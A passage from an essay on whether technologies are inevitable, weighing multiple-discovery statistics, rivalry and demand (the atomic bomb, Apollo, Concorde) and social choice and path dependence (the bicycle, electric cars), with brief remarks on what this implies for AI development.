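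Other methods give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited in the same parenthesis, as people do when two papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, a few hundredths of one per cent. But his method could detect a pair only if the papers had several citations and he had the full text of at least three papers that cited both, so it must have missed many. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 decisions in such cases from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the successful applications from roughly that period.

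To estimate how often inventions are reinvented over a longer period, Clancy starts from the finding that examiners later used about 14 per cent of American patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new. He estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections caused the application to fail, which gives about 8 per cent of patents reinvented in a decade. He does not put much weight on this figure because some of the later applicants may have been copying, and other people could have reinvented the device but found the patent first and stopped.

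Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, looked for independent efforts behind about 190 major inventions on a Wikipedia timeline, all from between 1800 and 1970. He reports in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that he found them for 105, or 55 per cent. This count includes ideas that were only described, if the mechanism could plausibly have worked. The transistor qualifies, for example, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, although he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of his time. Counting only successes and near-successes leaves 72, or 38 per cent. The legal scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies have two or more near-simultaneous inventors. Potter's count doesn't support so strong a claim, though he may have missed some failed rivals because records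 of them are often poor.

Potter suspects that his rate is higher than Clancy's because important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein's data provide good evidence for this. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

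Clancy shows that if there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will discover an idea, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent for an important idea, that falls to 12 per cent. So without its author, a typical paper might well go unwritten for decades, but someone else would probably write an important one sooner.

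### What the Poisson model implies

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. The apples are the discoveries open to scientists at a given time. If the average apple gets *m* hands, the share that get exactly *k* is close to *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!, known as the Poisson distribution.

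Suppose that scientists make each feasible discovery once on average in a generation, so *m* is 1. Then 37 per cent of the discoveries get exactly one discoverer, 26 per cent get two or more, and 37 per cent get none. A historian can study only the 63 per cent that somebody made, and 42 per cent of those are multiples. More than a third of feasible discoveries can therefore go unmade in a generation even when multiples are common enough to look like strong evidence that discoveries are bound to happen.

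If each possible discovery is made three times on average, scientists miss only 5 per cent of the discoveries, and 84 per cent of those they make are multiples. This could describe a field with three times as many researchers, or the original field after three generations if the missed discoveries stay open and people keep looking. A discovery that is quite uncertain within one generation can therefore be nearly certain within a century.

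Merton's list fits a Poisson distribution with an average of about one discoverer per discovery reasonably well, at least for small numbers of discoverers. Of its 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. An average of one predicts three times as many pairs as triples, and the list has three and a half times as many. Simonton later found a Poisson pattern in 1,546 cases. Kelly takes this pattern as a sign that chance largely determines who makes a discovery, and so that individual inventors are interchangeable. But chance would then also determine whether anyone makes the discovery at all.

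Kelly also reports an estimate by the inventor Danny Hillis that could mislead in the same way. Hillis suggested that perhaps 10,000 people think of an invention, one in ten of them sees how to do it, one in ten of those works out the details, and so on until one person gets it into wide use. Kelly thinks any reasonable person would conclude that someone is 100 per cent likely to succeed. If each of the 10,000 had an independent chance of one in 10,000, the average number of successes would be one, but the chance of no success would be 37 per cent. Other people can join at the later stages, as Hillis noted, and this makes failure less likely.

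The model also depends on assumptions that are probably false. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011) lists them for mathematical theorems: a theorem does not become easier to prove over time, the number of people who prove it in one period does not depend on how many proved it before, and all theorems are equally hard. But new tools make old problems easier, and mathematicians who hear that a theorem has been proved move on to other problems. Discoveries also differ greatly in how many people are looking for them.

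Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found signs of this inequality in four data sets, including Merton's and Simonton's. In all four, more discoveries had a large number of discoverers than would be expected under a Poisson distribution. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. One of their data sets treats influential papers as the same discovery if, judging by later citations, they displaced the same earlier paper, which is a loose definition. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, also show that the index Li and colleagues use can swing from its maximum to its minimum if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, so it could miss the simultaneous discoveries they were looking for.

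When scientists pay much more attention to some problems than others, inevitable discoveries can seem far more common than they are. Suppose that 100 discoveries are feasible. Ten are famous problems that would average five independent discoverers each, and the other 90 are obscure and would average 0.1. If the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution in each group, scientists would make about 18 or 19 of the discoveries, and more than half of those would be multiples, meaning they had more than one discoverer. A historian who looked only at the discoveries that were made would conclude, like Merton, that multiples are the rule. But scientists would have missed more than 80 discoveries, nearly all of them obscure.

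### What publication hides

The counts may also be too low because, as Merton pointed out, researchers may drop a question when they see others working on it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard noted that he had started on some questions but dropped them when he saw several other authors following the same line. No list of multiples includes what he would have found. A rival who carries on after someone else publishes gets credit only for confirming the result, so that discovery may not be counted either.

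How much this matters depends on how quickly news of a discovery stops others working on it. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of discoveries are multiples, and that a rival appears in the data only if they finish before the news reaches them. If the news takes a year, a discovery that its original author hadn't made would have about a 60 per cent chance of still being missing twenty years later. If the news takes a month, rivals must be finishing about twelve times as often to produce the same 2.5 per cent, and that chance falls below 1 per cent. Clancy assumes that the relevant period is the length of a project, a year or two, which fits Hagstrom's survey. In the protein data, though, both teams had finished before they learned of each other, so the period may have been only months and the implied rate of rediscovery much higher.

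Secrecy provides a better test because it keeps teams from learning of each other's results. During the Second World War, teams in several countries were racing to harness atomic energy, and enemies and wary allies hid their results from one another. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six of these teams independently worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to tell whether a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Japan's team came close. If the first team had published, we would probably know of one discoverer and perhaps five confirmations. Kelly adds that only two of the six used the formula in their experiments, and only one of those succeeded in making a bomb.

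In ordinary science, however, isolation seems to have made people work on different things. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from opposing countries also grew less similar each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, the work of Soviet and American mathematicians diverged for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

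The atomic teams all knew what they were looking for and why it mattered, which was much less true of mathematicians choosing their own questions. AGI is a famous goal too, so many people would probably take up the search if one company dropped it. But some of the ideas it needs may look unimportant beforehand, as neural networks did to most researchers in the 1970s. Clancy thinks such ideas are the most fragile, because few people work on them and someone else may take a very long time to find one. Potter is less worried, since his list included inventions whose importance people saw only later, and the rate of multiples was still high. He admits this is weak evidence, because he did not count those inventions separately.

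### What the discoverers shared

Even a perfect count of multiples would not prove that inventions are inevitable. Some philosophers of science reject that inference because shared background knowledge, as with the electric lamp, may lead the discoverers to the same result. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. The atomic teams kept secrets from one another, but they had all read about the discovery of nuclear fission before the secrecy began.

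Multiples are evidence that a discovery was likely given what people already knew. The discovery was inevitable only if that knowledge, and whatever it rested on, was inevitable too. A defender can reply that the earlier steps also had multiples. This strengthens the case, but small chances of delay add up over many steps. If an invention depends on ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming on schedule once the one before it has, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. If people take the missed steps later, the invention still comes, but late.

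The isolated continents offered the best test of this view because their peoples did not share a literature. The results were mixed. Kelly found similar sequences of inventions across the continents, but Mesoamerica had no carts. AI companies, by contrast, read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same few suppliers. When two of them reach the same result within months of each other, that is good evidence that either could have reached it without the other, but much weaker evidence that anyone would have reached it by then without the papers and the chips.

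## The view that rivalry, money and demand set the pace

On the view that rivalry, money and demand set the pace, people build a feasible technology when a state or firm expects to gain from it or fears that a rival will get it first. AI companies, for example, have to pay for their chips, and somebody has to decide that the purchase is worth it. Lovely writes in his newsletter Obsolete that when people ask whether anyone should build AGI, perhaps the most common reply is that it is too useful not to build. That is a claim about demand, and it could be true even if no researcher enjoyed the work.

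Unlike the others, this view predicts that if the money stops, the technology will stop too, even after somebody has shown that it works.

### Von Neumann on why a ban would fail

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb and later joined the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in Fortune, von Neumann (1955) argued that the world had run out of room. The industrial powers had long been able to relieve their tensions by expanding into new territory, but by 1955 even the largest countries were small compared with the reach of their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could do each other so much damage that he saw little chance of "a purely passive equilibrium".

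He also considered whether governments could ban the most dangerous technologies, and called this a "pseudosolution". His reasons appear in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), which reprints most of the essay with a blogger's comments. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long. Governments had managed to keep military science secret for perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last much longer. Whoever broke it could also use the forbidden technique as a weapon, which put "a competitive premium on infringement". The ban would therefore have to be worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made it necessary.

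Von Neumann expected states to use climate control as a weapon once they had it, writing that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited." This sounds like Altman's sentence, but von Neumann also wrote that what could be done was no guide to what should be done. He thought abolishing war would be a much better solution than banning technologies. His argument about the premium would lose its force in a world without rivals. Another of his arguments, that prohibiting invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, does not depend on rivalry.

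A little algebra shows how large the premium can be. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will build a certain weapon. Having the weapon alone is worth *g* to the state. If the rival builds it too, having one spares the state a loss of *l*. The weapon costs *c*. The state gains by building it if

(1 − *p*)*g* + *pl* > *c*.

A peaceful state that wants no advantage over anyone has a *g* of zero, but it will still build the weapon if *pl* is greater than *c*. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, it will build whenever it thinks the chance of a rival doing so is above 2 per cent. Even inspections that cut its estimate from 50 per cent to 5 per cent would not change its decision. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to ban a decisive weapon, but the calculation leaves out penalties for cheating, which would raise *c*, and the possibility that building the weapon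 provokes the rival. It also depends on the state's beliefs about its rival, which may be wrong.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, extends the argument from weapons to technology in general. He published the idea in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

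Dafoe was defending technological determinism, which, by his account, most scholars of technology treated as a straw man. He separates several claims that go by that name. One is that a designer can build a political aim into a technology, as the planners of Paris did with wide, straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. Another is that large systems acquire momentum. A city that has spread out to suit cars, for example, is hard to make walkable. Some determinists stress unintended consequences, arguing that inventions change history in ways nobody chose. Dafoe accepts part of each claim, but they don't explain why similar technologies spread to societies that wanted very different things.

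Competition might set the pace. Any group can ignore a new technology while its rivals ignore it too. If one of them adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to follow or lose resources to that group. Dafoe thinks this pressure exists even when there is no war, because leaders anticipate defeat, much as an engineer tests a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing an aeroplane. Because wars are rare, a historian who studies several centuries is more likely to notice the pressure than one who studies a single workshop or decade and mostly sees people making choices.

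Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, restricted firearms and most contact with foreigners. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. The regime fell about fifteen years later, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Japan's gunsmiths had gone on making matchlocks, so Dafoe goes too far when he says the country lost the technology of firearms, but its weapons did fall far behind.

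The example supports his mechanism but shows how slowly it can work. As his interviewer Rob Wiblin points out, the sea protected Japan from invasion, and a country on the plains of Asia would have had much less freedom. Competition took more than two centuries to reach Japan, and the date depended on an American decision. A forecaster who knows that rivals will eventually force a technology on everyone still has to find out how close those rivals are.

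Dafoe also gives a more peaceful example, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain had many small, local power stations, which arguably suited its ideas about local democracy, and Dafoe says it kept them until the costs became excessive in the Second World War. But Parliament had already provided for a national grid in 1926. Cost seems to have been enough to bring about the change on its own, or nearly so, which supports the economic half of his theory more than the military half.

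Milner and Solstad's statistical work in *Technological Change and the International System* reaches a similar conclusion to Dafoe's. They argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between states is stronger, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. They also note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad, so their argument is about how technology spreads, as is most of Dafoe's. Since no rival has the technology yet, the first state to build it can only fear that one soon will.

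### Demand pull and technology push

Economists have had a similar debate, mostly about firms. In the demand-pull account, inventors work on whatever they expect to sell. In the technology-push account, a scientific or technical breakthrough makes a new product possible, and customers come later.

The best-known evidence for demand pull comes from the economist Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared the number of American patents on an industry's equipment with the industry's investment. In railways the two rose and fell together over many decades, and patents tended to lag slightly behind investment. If discoveries had been driving investment, one would expect the patents to come first. Industries that bought more equipment also attracted more patents. Schmookler also found that inventors kept patenting improvements to horseshoes until cars began to replace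 horses, then lost interest, although they still knew as much about iron.

By the 1970s several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, "calling forth" innovations. This interested governments, because if demand matters most, they have less reason to pay for basic research. *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed the studies and found that they did not support the conclusion. The studies had often confused demand with need. Almost any successful product meets some need, and countless needs go unmet, so the existence of a need explains very little. Economists define demand as the amount people would buy at each price. If a discovery makes a product cheaper and people buy more of it, sales have gone up but demand in this sense has not.

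Schmookler's work withstands this criticism better than most, because investment in railways changed from decade to decade, while the wish for light after dark did not. But he counted patents, and problems that nobody solved produced none. His figures are therefore good evidence that money determines which feasible problems inventors work on, but they can't show that money makes a problem soluble.

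Most economists now accept that both sides were partly right. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, a 2012 review of the most influential articles, confirmed both technology and demand as sources of innovation. A passage quoted in Open University's *Third-generation innovation* calls the pure forms of the two models "extreme and atypical". It helps to separate the effects of technology and demand when explaining why an invention appeared when it did. Technology sets the earliest date at which it could appear, and demand strongly affects how long after that it does. Large state projects are a good test of this because their budgets are dated.

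### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists in every major country knew of it within a few months, but it was still unclear whether a bomb would be small enough to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough. Their estimate was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb used more than ten times as much, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. Leaving cost aside, the bomb was probably feasible by about 1941, when scientists had promising ways to get the material.

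The United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, less than 1 per cent of what it spent on the war. Most of this went on factories to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and only a small part on designing the bomb at Los Alamos. The first test was on 16 July 1945, just over six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin.

The Americans wanted above all to have the bomb before Germany did. The German army began supporting research in 1939, but early in 1942 it concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the work back to civilian scientists. Germany spent roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent, and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. For most of the project, the Americans were racing against a country that had largely given up on building a bomb. Their estimate of *p* in the inequality above was far too high,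 but the possible loss was so great that a much lower estimate would have led to the same decision.

All the main contenders had the same physics to work with, and their dates were very different.

| Country | Decision to go ahead in earnest | First test | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
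| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
| Germany | Never | None | – |

Britain tested its bomb about seven years after the United States did, and decided to build it a little over five years after. So most of the gap comes from when each government decided, and the rest from how quickly its scientists and factories could do the work. The decision dates are debatable. Roosevelt approved a greatly expanded effort in October 1941 but did not approve the factories until the following June, and the Soviet Union had a small project from 1943. A later American date would make the American project look even faster.

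The Soviet and British bomb projects had much less to find out than the American one. Soviet spies had sent home a description of the plutonium bomb, and several British scientists had helped to design it. Both countries also knew that it worked. They still took longer than the Americans, who knew none of this when they began but had a much larger economy and no fighting on their own soil. Once physicists understood fission, how soon a country built a bomb seems to have depended more on money and industry than on further knowledge.

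As Dafoe would expect, the decisions to build atomic bombs influenced one another. Stalin ordered an all-out effort two weeks after Hiroshima. Britain's foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued for a British bomb partly because he resented how his American counterpart had spoken to him.

Nobody can say when the first atomic bomb would have appeared without the war. The Soviet and British projects took four to six years with full government backing and the certainty that a bomb could work. A peacetime government would have lacked that certainty and had little reason to hurry. A reasonable guess is that the war brought the bomb forward by several years. No amount of spending could have produced one in 1937, because nobody yet knew that uranium could split.

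The wish for the bomb has never faded, so it is harder to say what would happen if it did. The fear of a German bomb had gone by the spring of 1945, but the war with Japan was still on, and then the Soviet Union became the rival. As the Cold War ended and in the years since, the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1964 has given up its weapons.

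### The crewed Moon landing

When President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon within the decade, Americans had fifteen minutes' experience of flying people in space. They had no rocket big enough, and nobody had ever joined two spacecraft together in orbit. But the project needed no new physics, and work on the largest rocket engine was already under way. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, so if cost is ignored, a landing was probably feasible from about the time Kennedy spoke.

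The American government paid for the whole Apollo programme, which cost about $25 billion. In 1966 NASA received about 4.4 per cent of the federal budget, and more than half of that went to Apollo. Today NASA receives less than half of one per cent.

Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, which had put the first man in orbit six weeks before his speech. In a private meeting recorded in November 1962, he told the head of NASA, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and that they were spending so much to get to the Moon before the Russians. The engineers may well have found the problem technically sweet, but Kennedy apparently didn't share their interest.

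The US government began to lose interest in going to the Moon before the first landing in 1969. NASA's budget fell after 1966. The agency decided in 1968 to stop making the Saturn V, the rocket that took the astronauts to the Moon, and in 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings. Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches. The Soviet government gave up on it in 1974 and continued for years to deny that it had been in a race to the Moon.

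Presidents George H. W. Bush, in 1989, and George W. Bush, in 2004, proposed returning to the Moon, but neither plan led to a landing. The current programme, Artemis, dates from 2017, and in 2019 the government set it a target of landing in 2024. In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon and back without landing. Artemis's first landing is planned for 2028, according to the schedule NASA announced early in 2026. China hopes to land its own astronauts by 2030, and American politicians who support Artemis often mention this.

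By October 2026 Artemis had lasted longer than the eight years and two months between Kennedy's speech and the first Moon landing. The physics hasn't changed and computers are much better, but the government no longer spends 2 per cent of its budget on its Moon programme, and the factories that made the Saturn V closed long ago. NASA also wants to stay longer on the Moon and accepts less risk. A technology that people stop using can become harder to build again, because the skills and suppliers disappear.

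### The supersonic airliner

A supersonic airliner was feasible by about the end of the 1950s, when the US Air Force's B-58 bomber could fly at twice the speed of sound. An airliner had to hold that speed for hours with passengers aboard, which was a hard engineering problem but didn't require a new discovery.

Britain and France agreed by treaty in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. Their governments paid, since no manufacturer would have taken the risk. The first estimate was around £150 million, but by the time Concorde entered service the cost had passed £1 billion, only partly because of inflation. The two governments wanted to keep their aircraft industries alive against American competition, and Britain also hoped to show it would be a good partner in the European Common Market, which it was trying to join. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964 but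 found that the treaty had no provision for leaving.

Rivalry quickly spread the idea of a supersonic airliner. In June 1963 Pan American, the leading American airline on international routes, took options on Concorde, and the next day Kennedy announced an American version. Boeing won the contract, and the government paid most of the cost. The Soviet Union built the Tu-144, which first flew two months before Concorde but carried passengers for only about seven months.

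The wish for a supersonic airliner faded first in the United States. Congress stopped paying for the Boeing aircraft in March 1971, before the company had finished a prototype, after a campaign by people who objected to the cost and the noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole route, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Pan American and another large airline, TWA, had given up their options on Concorde a few months earlier, so the ban itself did not cause them to withdraw, although they could see it coming. The price of oil then rose about fourfold within a year, which was very bad for an aircraft that used so much fuel per passenger.

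Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, and they flew fourteen of them. Service began in January 1976 and ended in October 2003, after a crash in 2000 and a fall in passenger numbers. People paid high fares to cross the Atlantic in three and a half hours, so Concorde was practical in a narrow sense, but the fares never came close to covering the cost of developing it. No airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired.

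The ban may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it and replace it with a noise limit. The order gave the agency until December 2026 to propose the limit and until June 2027 to finalize it. Boom, an American company, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and hopes to carry passengers around the end of the decade. Repeal would test whether the ban was the main obstacle to supersonic airliners. If it was, they should return once it is gone, but if the problem was always cost, lifting the ban will make much less difference.

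The Moon landings and Concorde both support the prediction that a technology stops when its funding ends. Both worked, and the knowledge behind them survived, yet both disappeared for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology happens because it is possible. Boeing's cancelled airliner differs from these because it never flew. It probably could have, but Congress lost patience with the project.

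### What money cannot call up

Demand can't produce something that isn't feasible. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, but Los Alamos had no workable design for another year, despite the money and a frightening rival. A passage quoted in Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* grants that markets or national needs often set the agenda for technology, but adds that the agenda isn't guaranteed to succeed. The author also points out that rich modern societies are extremely inventive without any pressing need, citing the iPod and Botox.

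Von Neumann's own forecasts show that rivalry and demand don't always bring a technology quickly. He expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades, on a scale that was hard to imagine in 1955, and he saw the military attractions. More than sixty years later, Fabius Maximus comments that nobody can predict the effects of such interventions well enough, and that "We are not even close". Von Neumann also thought that energy might be free within a few decades. It still isn't, although demand for cheap energy has been enormous ever since.

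A defender of the view can answer that money can buy some of the prerequisites. Nobody had a factory for separating uranium in 1941, and the Manhattan Project built one. Apollo paid for the giant rocket it needed. Spending works this way when people already understand the principle and what remains is mostly engineering. It is much less reliable when they still need an idea, as they did with the hydrogen bomb.

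The choice of cases is also biased, because the bomb and the Moon landing are famous for having succeeded. Governments have funded research into fusion power since the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity. A fair estimate of what money can do would have to include projects like that.

Another objection is that the Moon landing and Concorde were prestige projects, so their disappearance is weak evidence about valuable technologies. According to Drago, Mechanize takes this view, dismissing Apollo as useless and holding that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago replies that Apollo's strategic benefits looked large at the time because both superpowers saw their conflict as existential, and that the program also gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market.

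Drago is right that Apollo was useful, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because most of its strategic value went to whoever landed first. Once the Americans had done it, a Soviet landing would have won little admiration, and even the later American landings added less than the first. By contrast, the Soviet Union and Britain both badly wanted the bomb after the Americans had it, and any country that gave it up while its rivals kept theirs would have felt weaker every year. Concorde created no such pressure, because an airline that flew slower aircraft lost very little and usually made more money.

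A useful question is whether a rival that came second would want the technology nearly as much as the one that came first. This is better than Mechanize's test, because one can often answer it before knowing whether anyone will build the technology. If the second rival would want it much less, people can lose interest and abandon the technology after it arrives, as they did with Moon landings. If it would want it nearly as much, each success gives the remaining rivals a stronger reason to continue. AI companies keep training new models after a competitor has released a better one, which suggests that AI is closer to the bomb than to Apollo in this respect.

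## The view that people and institutions choose among possible technologies

Competition may force a company to build something without determining what it builds. In the 1920s American manufacturers could make refrigerators that ran on electricity or gas. The gas machine needed no motor and was nearly silent, yet most kitchens ended up with the electric one. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes this to the electric power industry's influence over consumers. On the view that people and institutions choose, such cases are normal, because people could build many more technologies at any time than they do, and interests, habits and accidents determine which ones appear.

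The refrigerator example also shows a weakness in this view. Kitchens would have had refrigerators whichever motor became standard. It is much easier to show that people chose the form of a technology than that they could have chosen not to have it.

### The bicycle

In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a front wheel about as high as a man's chest. The pedals turned this wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. It also put him high above the road, and he could easily go head first over the handlebars.

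In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the bicycle to show that society shapes machines. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Physicists accepted X-rays, and for a while some also accepted N-rays, which do not exist. A sociologist who follows the rule can't explain the belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays are real. Likewise, a historian who applies it to machines can't say that the modern bicycle won because it was better, and has to ask who thought it was better and what they wanted it for.

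The first step is to find the groups who saw the bicycle in the same way. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling. Young men liked the high-wheeler partly because it was fast and frightening, while women in long skirts found it dangerous and hard to mount. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility" and the end of the disagreement "closure".

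Closure can happen when people change their minds about what a device is for. *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the theory, gives the example of the air tyre. Few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and awkward to make. John Boyd Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which did not bother sporting cyclists. They accepted it when they found that it made them faster. By 1898 cyclists took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, make the general point that technical constraints leave room for several designs, so a different one could have won.

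I'm not sure the bicycle supports so much.

By the 1880s, builders could use a chain and gears to make a bicycle with small wheels as fast as one with a big wheel, so a safe bicycle no longer had to be slow. Athletes and cautious riders could then want the same machine. A determinist can fairly say that engineering ended the dispute. The opponents of cycling, who wanted no bicycles at all, did not get their way.

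The theory also has critics among sociologists. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether designs stabilise and whether the theory deals adequately with conflicts between groups. Mountain bikers changed a design that had seemed settled for most of a century, though they kept its two equal-sized wheels, chain and air-filled tyres.

### Early leads

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether the history of life would turn out the same if it ran again from an earlier point. He thought even a tiny early change would lead to a radically different outcome. Clancy asks the same question about technology in his 2022 essay. The answer depends on path dependence, the degree to which early and partly accidental choices determine which technologies people develop later.

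Clancy's case for strong path dependence begins with the number of possible technologies. Many inventions combine things that already exist, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. Inventors can have tried only a tiny share of these, and Clancy thinks their search has been haphazard. A few of their inventions then get an early lead, often by accident, and that lead helps them get further ahead.

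A simple game shows how this can happen. A bag starts with one red and one black ball. On each turn, a player takes out a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After thousands of turns, the share of red balls hardly moves. It is equally likely to have settled anywhere between none and all, and the first few draws largely decide where. Someone who saw only the last thousand turns might look for a deep reason why the share was, say, 71 per cent. Similarly, a technology with an early lead attracts more users, engineers and repair shops, which make it more attractive to the next buyer.

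Mokyr gives the example of radio. By the end of the First World War, engineers could transmit continuous waves with an electric arc, a high-frequency alternator or a vacuum tube. He sees no obvious technical reason why the tube had to become the standard. The example is doubtful, because a tube could also amplify a weak signal, which made it useful in receivers.

The electric car is a better example. In 1900 American factories built more electric cars than petrol ones, but petrol then dominated for a century. In 2001 Mokyr used the electric car to illustrate hindsight, since people usually dismissed it as something that could never have succeeded. Much better batteries have since weakened petrol's lead, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids.

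Clancy thinks Gould's conclusion goes too far for technology. There may be a vast number of possible combinations but only a small number of useful ones. People can probably discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead and reject most combinations without building them, which evolution cannot do. He therefore suspects that a different history would still have produced broadly similar kinds of technology, though he thinks policy can do a lot to steer technology.

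The same arithmetic of combinations can even support the case for inevitability. Suppose one pair of tools in a thousand makes a useful new tool. A society with 20 tools has 190 pairs and will probably find nothing, while one with 200 tools has 19,900 pairs and can expect to find about 20. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models of this kind, in which random tinkering produces a long period of slow growth and then an explosion. The models imply that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere at some time, perhaps under any institutions that left people free to tinker, but they do not explain why it happened in Britain.

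### Mokyr's three kinds of chance

Mokyr disagrees. He thinks the industrial revolution probably would not have happened anywhere, at least in a similar form, if it had not happened in the West. In his view, tinkerers who don't know why something works soon run out of ways to improve it, so growth would have faded if people had not come to understand nature better.

Mokyr compares technology to biological evolution, in which selection can act only on the mutations that happen to occur. Chance affects whether people acquire a piece of knowledge about nature, whether they turn it into a technique, and whether they adopt the technique. He admits that the comparison is loose, because engineers search and buyers choose deliberately. But their standards vary between societies. For example, he says that religious strictures kept the printing press out of the Islamic world for centuries.

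The first two points fit into a short formula. If *T* is a technique and *K* the knowledge behind it, then

P(*T*) = P(*T* | *K*) P(*K*) + P(*T* | not *K*) P(not *K*).

Suppose the knowledge had a 20 per cent chance of emerging, and the technique was 90 per cent likely with it and 1 per cent likely without it. The technique's overall chance was then just under 19 per cent. Multiple discoveries of the technique are evidence about how likely it was once the knowledge existed, but not about how likely the knowledge was to emerge.

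The telegraph shows how different knowledge might have led to different technology. Around 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that an electric current moved a compass needle. Mokyr considers what followed, including the electromagnetic telegraph, close to inevitable. Without Ørsted's discovery, inventors could have sent messages using the chemical effects of a current, as some were still trying to do in the 1840s. Without batteries, governments might have extended the French semaphore, a chain of towers with movable arms. In good conditions it could send a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, while a rider took two days. At their peak the semaphore lines had 530 stations. People would have had fast messages in all three cases, though the semaphore could hardly have led to the telephone.

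How inevitable something looks therefore depends on the starting date. Mokyr thinks the industrial revolution was improbable as of 1400, but that by 1688 it would have taken more than a small accident to prevent it. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Pievani warns that hindsight makes chance events look destined, and that nobody knows how many routes led to a given discovery. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that there were few routes.

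Mokyr's argument offers less hope than it first seems to for people who want to steer a technology now. In his account, chance mostly affects what people come to know. He thinks that if history were rerun with the same knowledge, techniques would differ in detail but not in essence. The knowledge behind today's AI has already been published in thousands of papers.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

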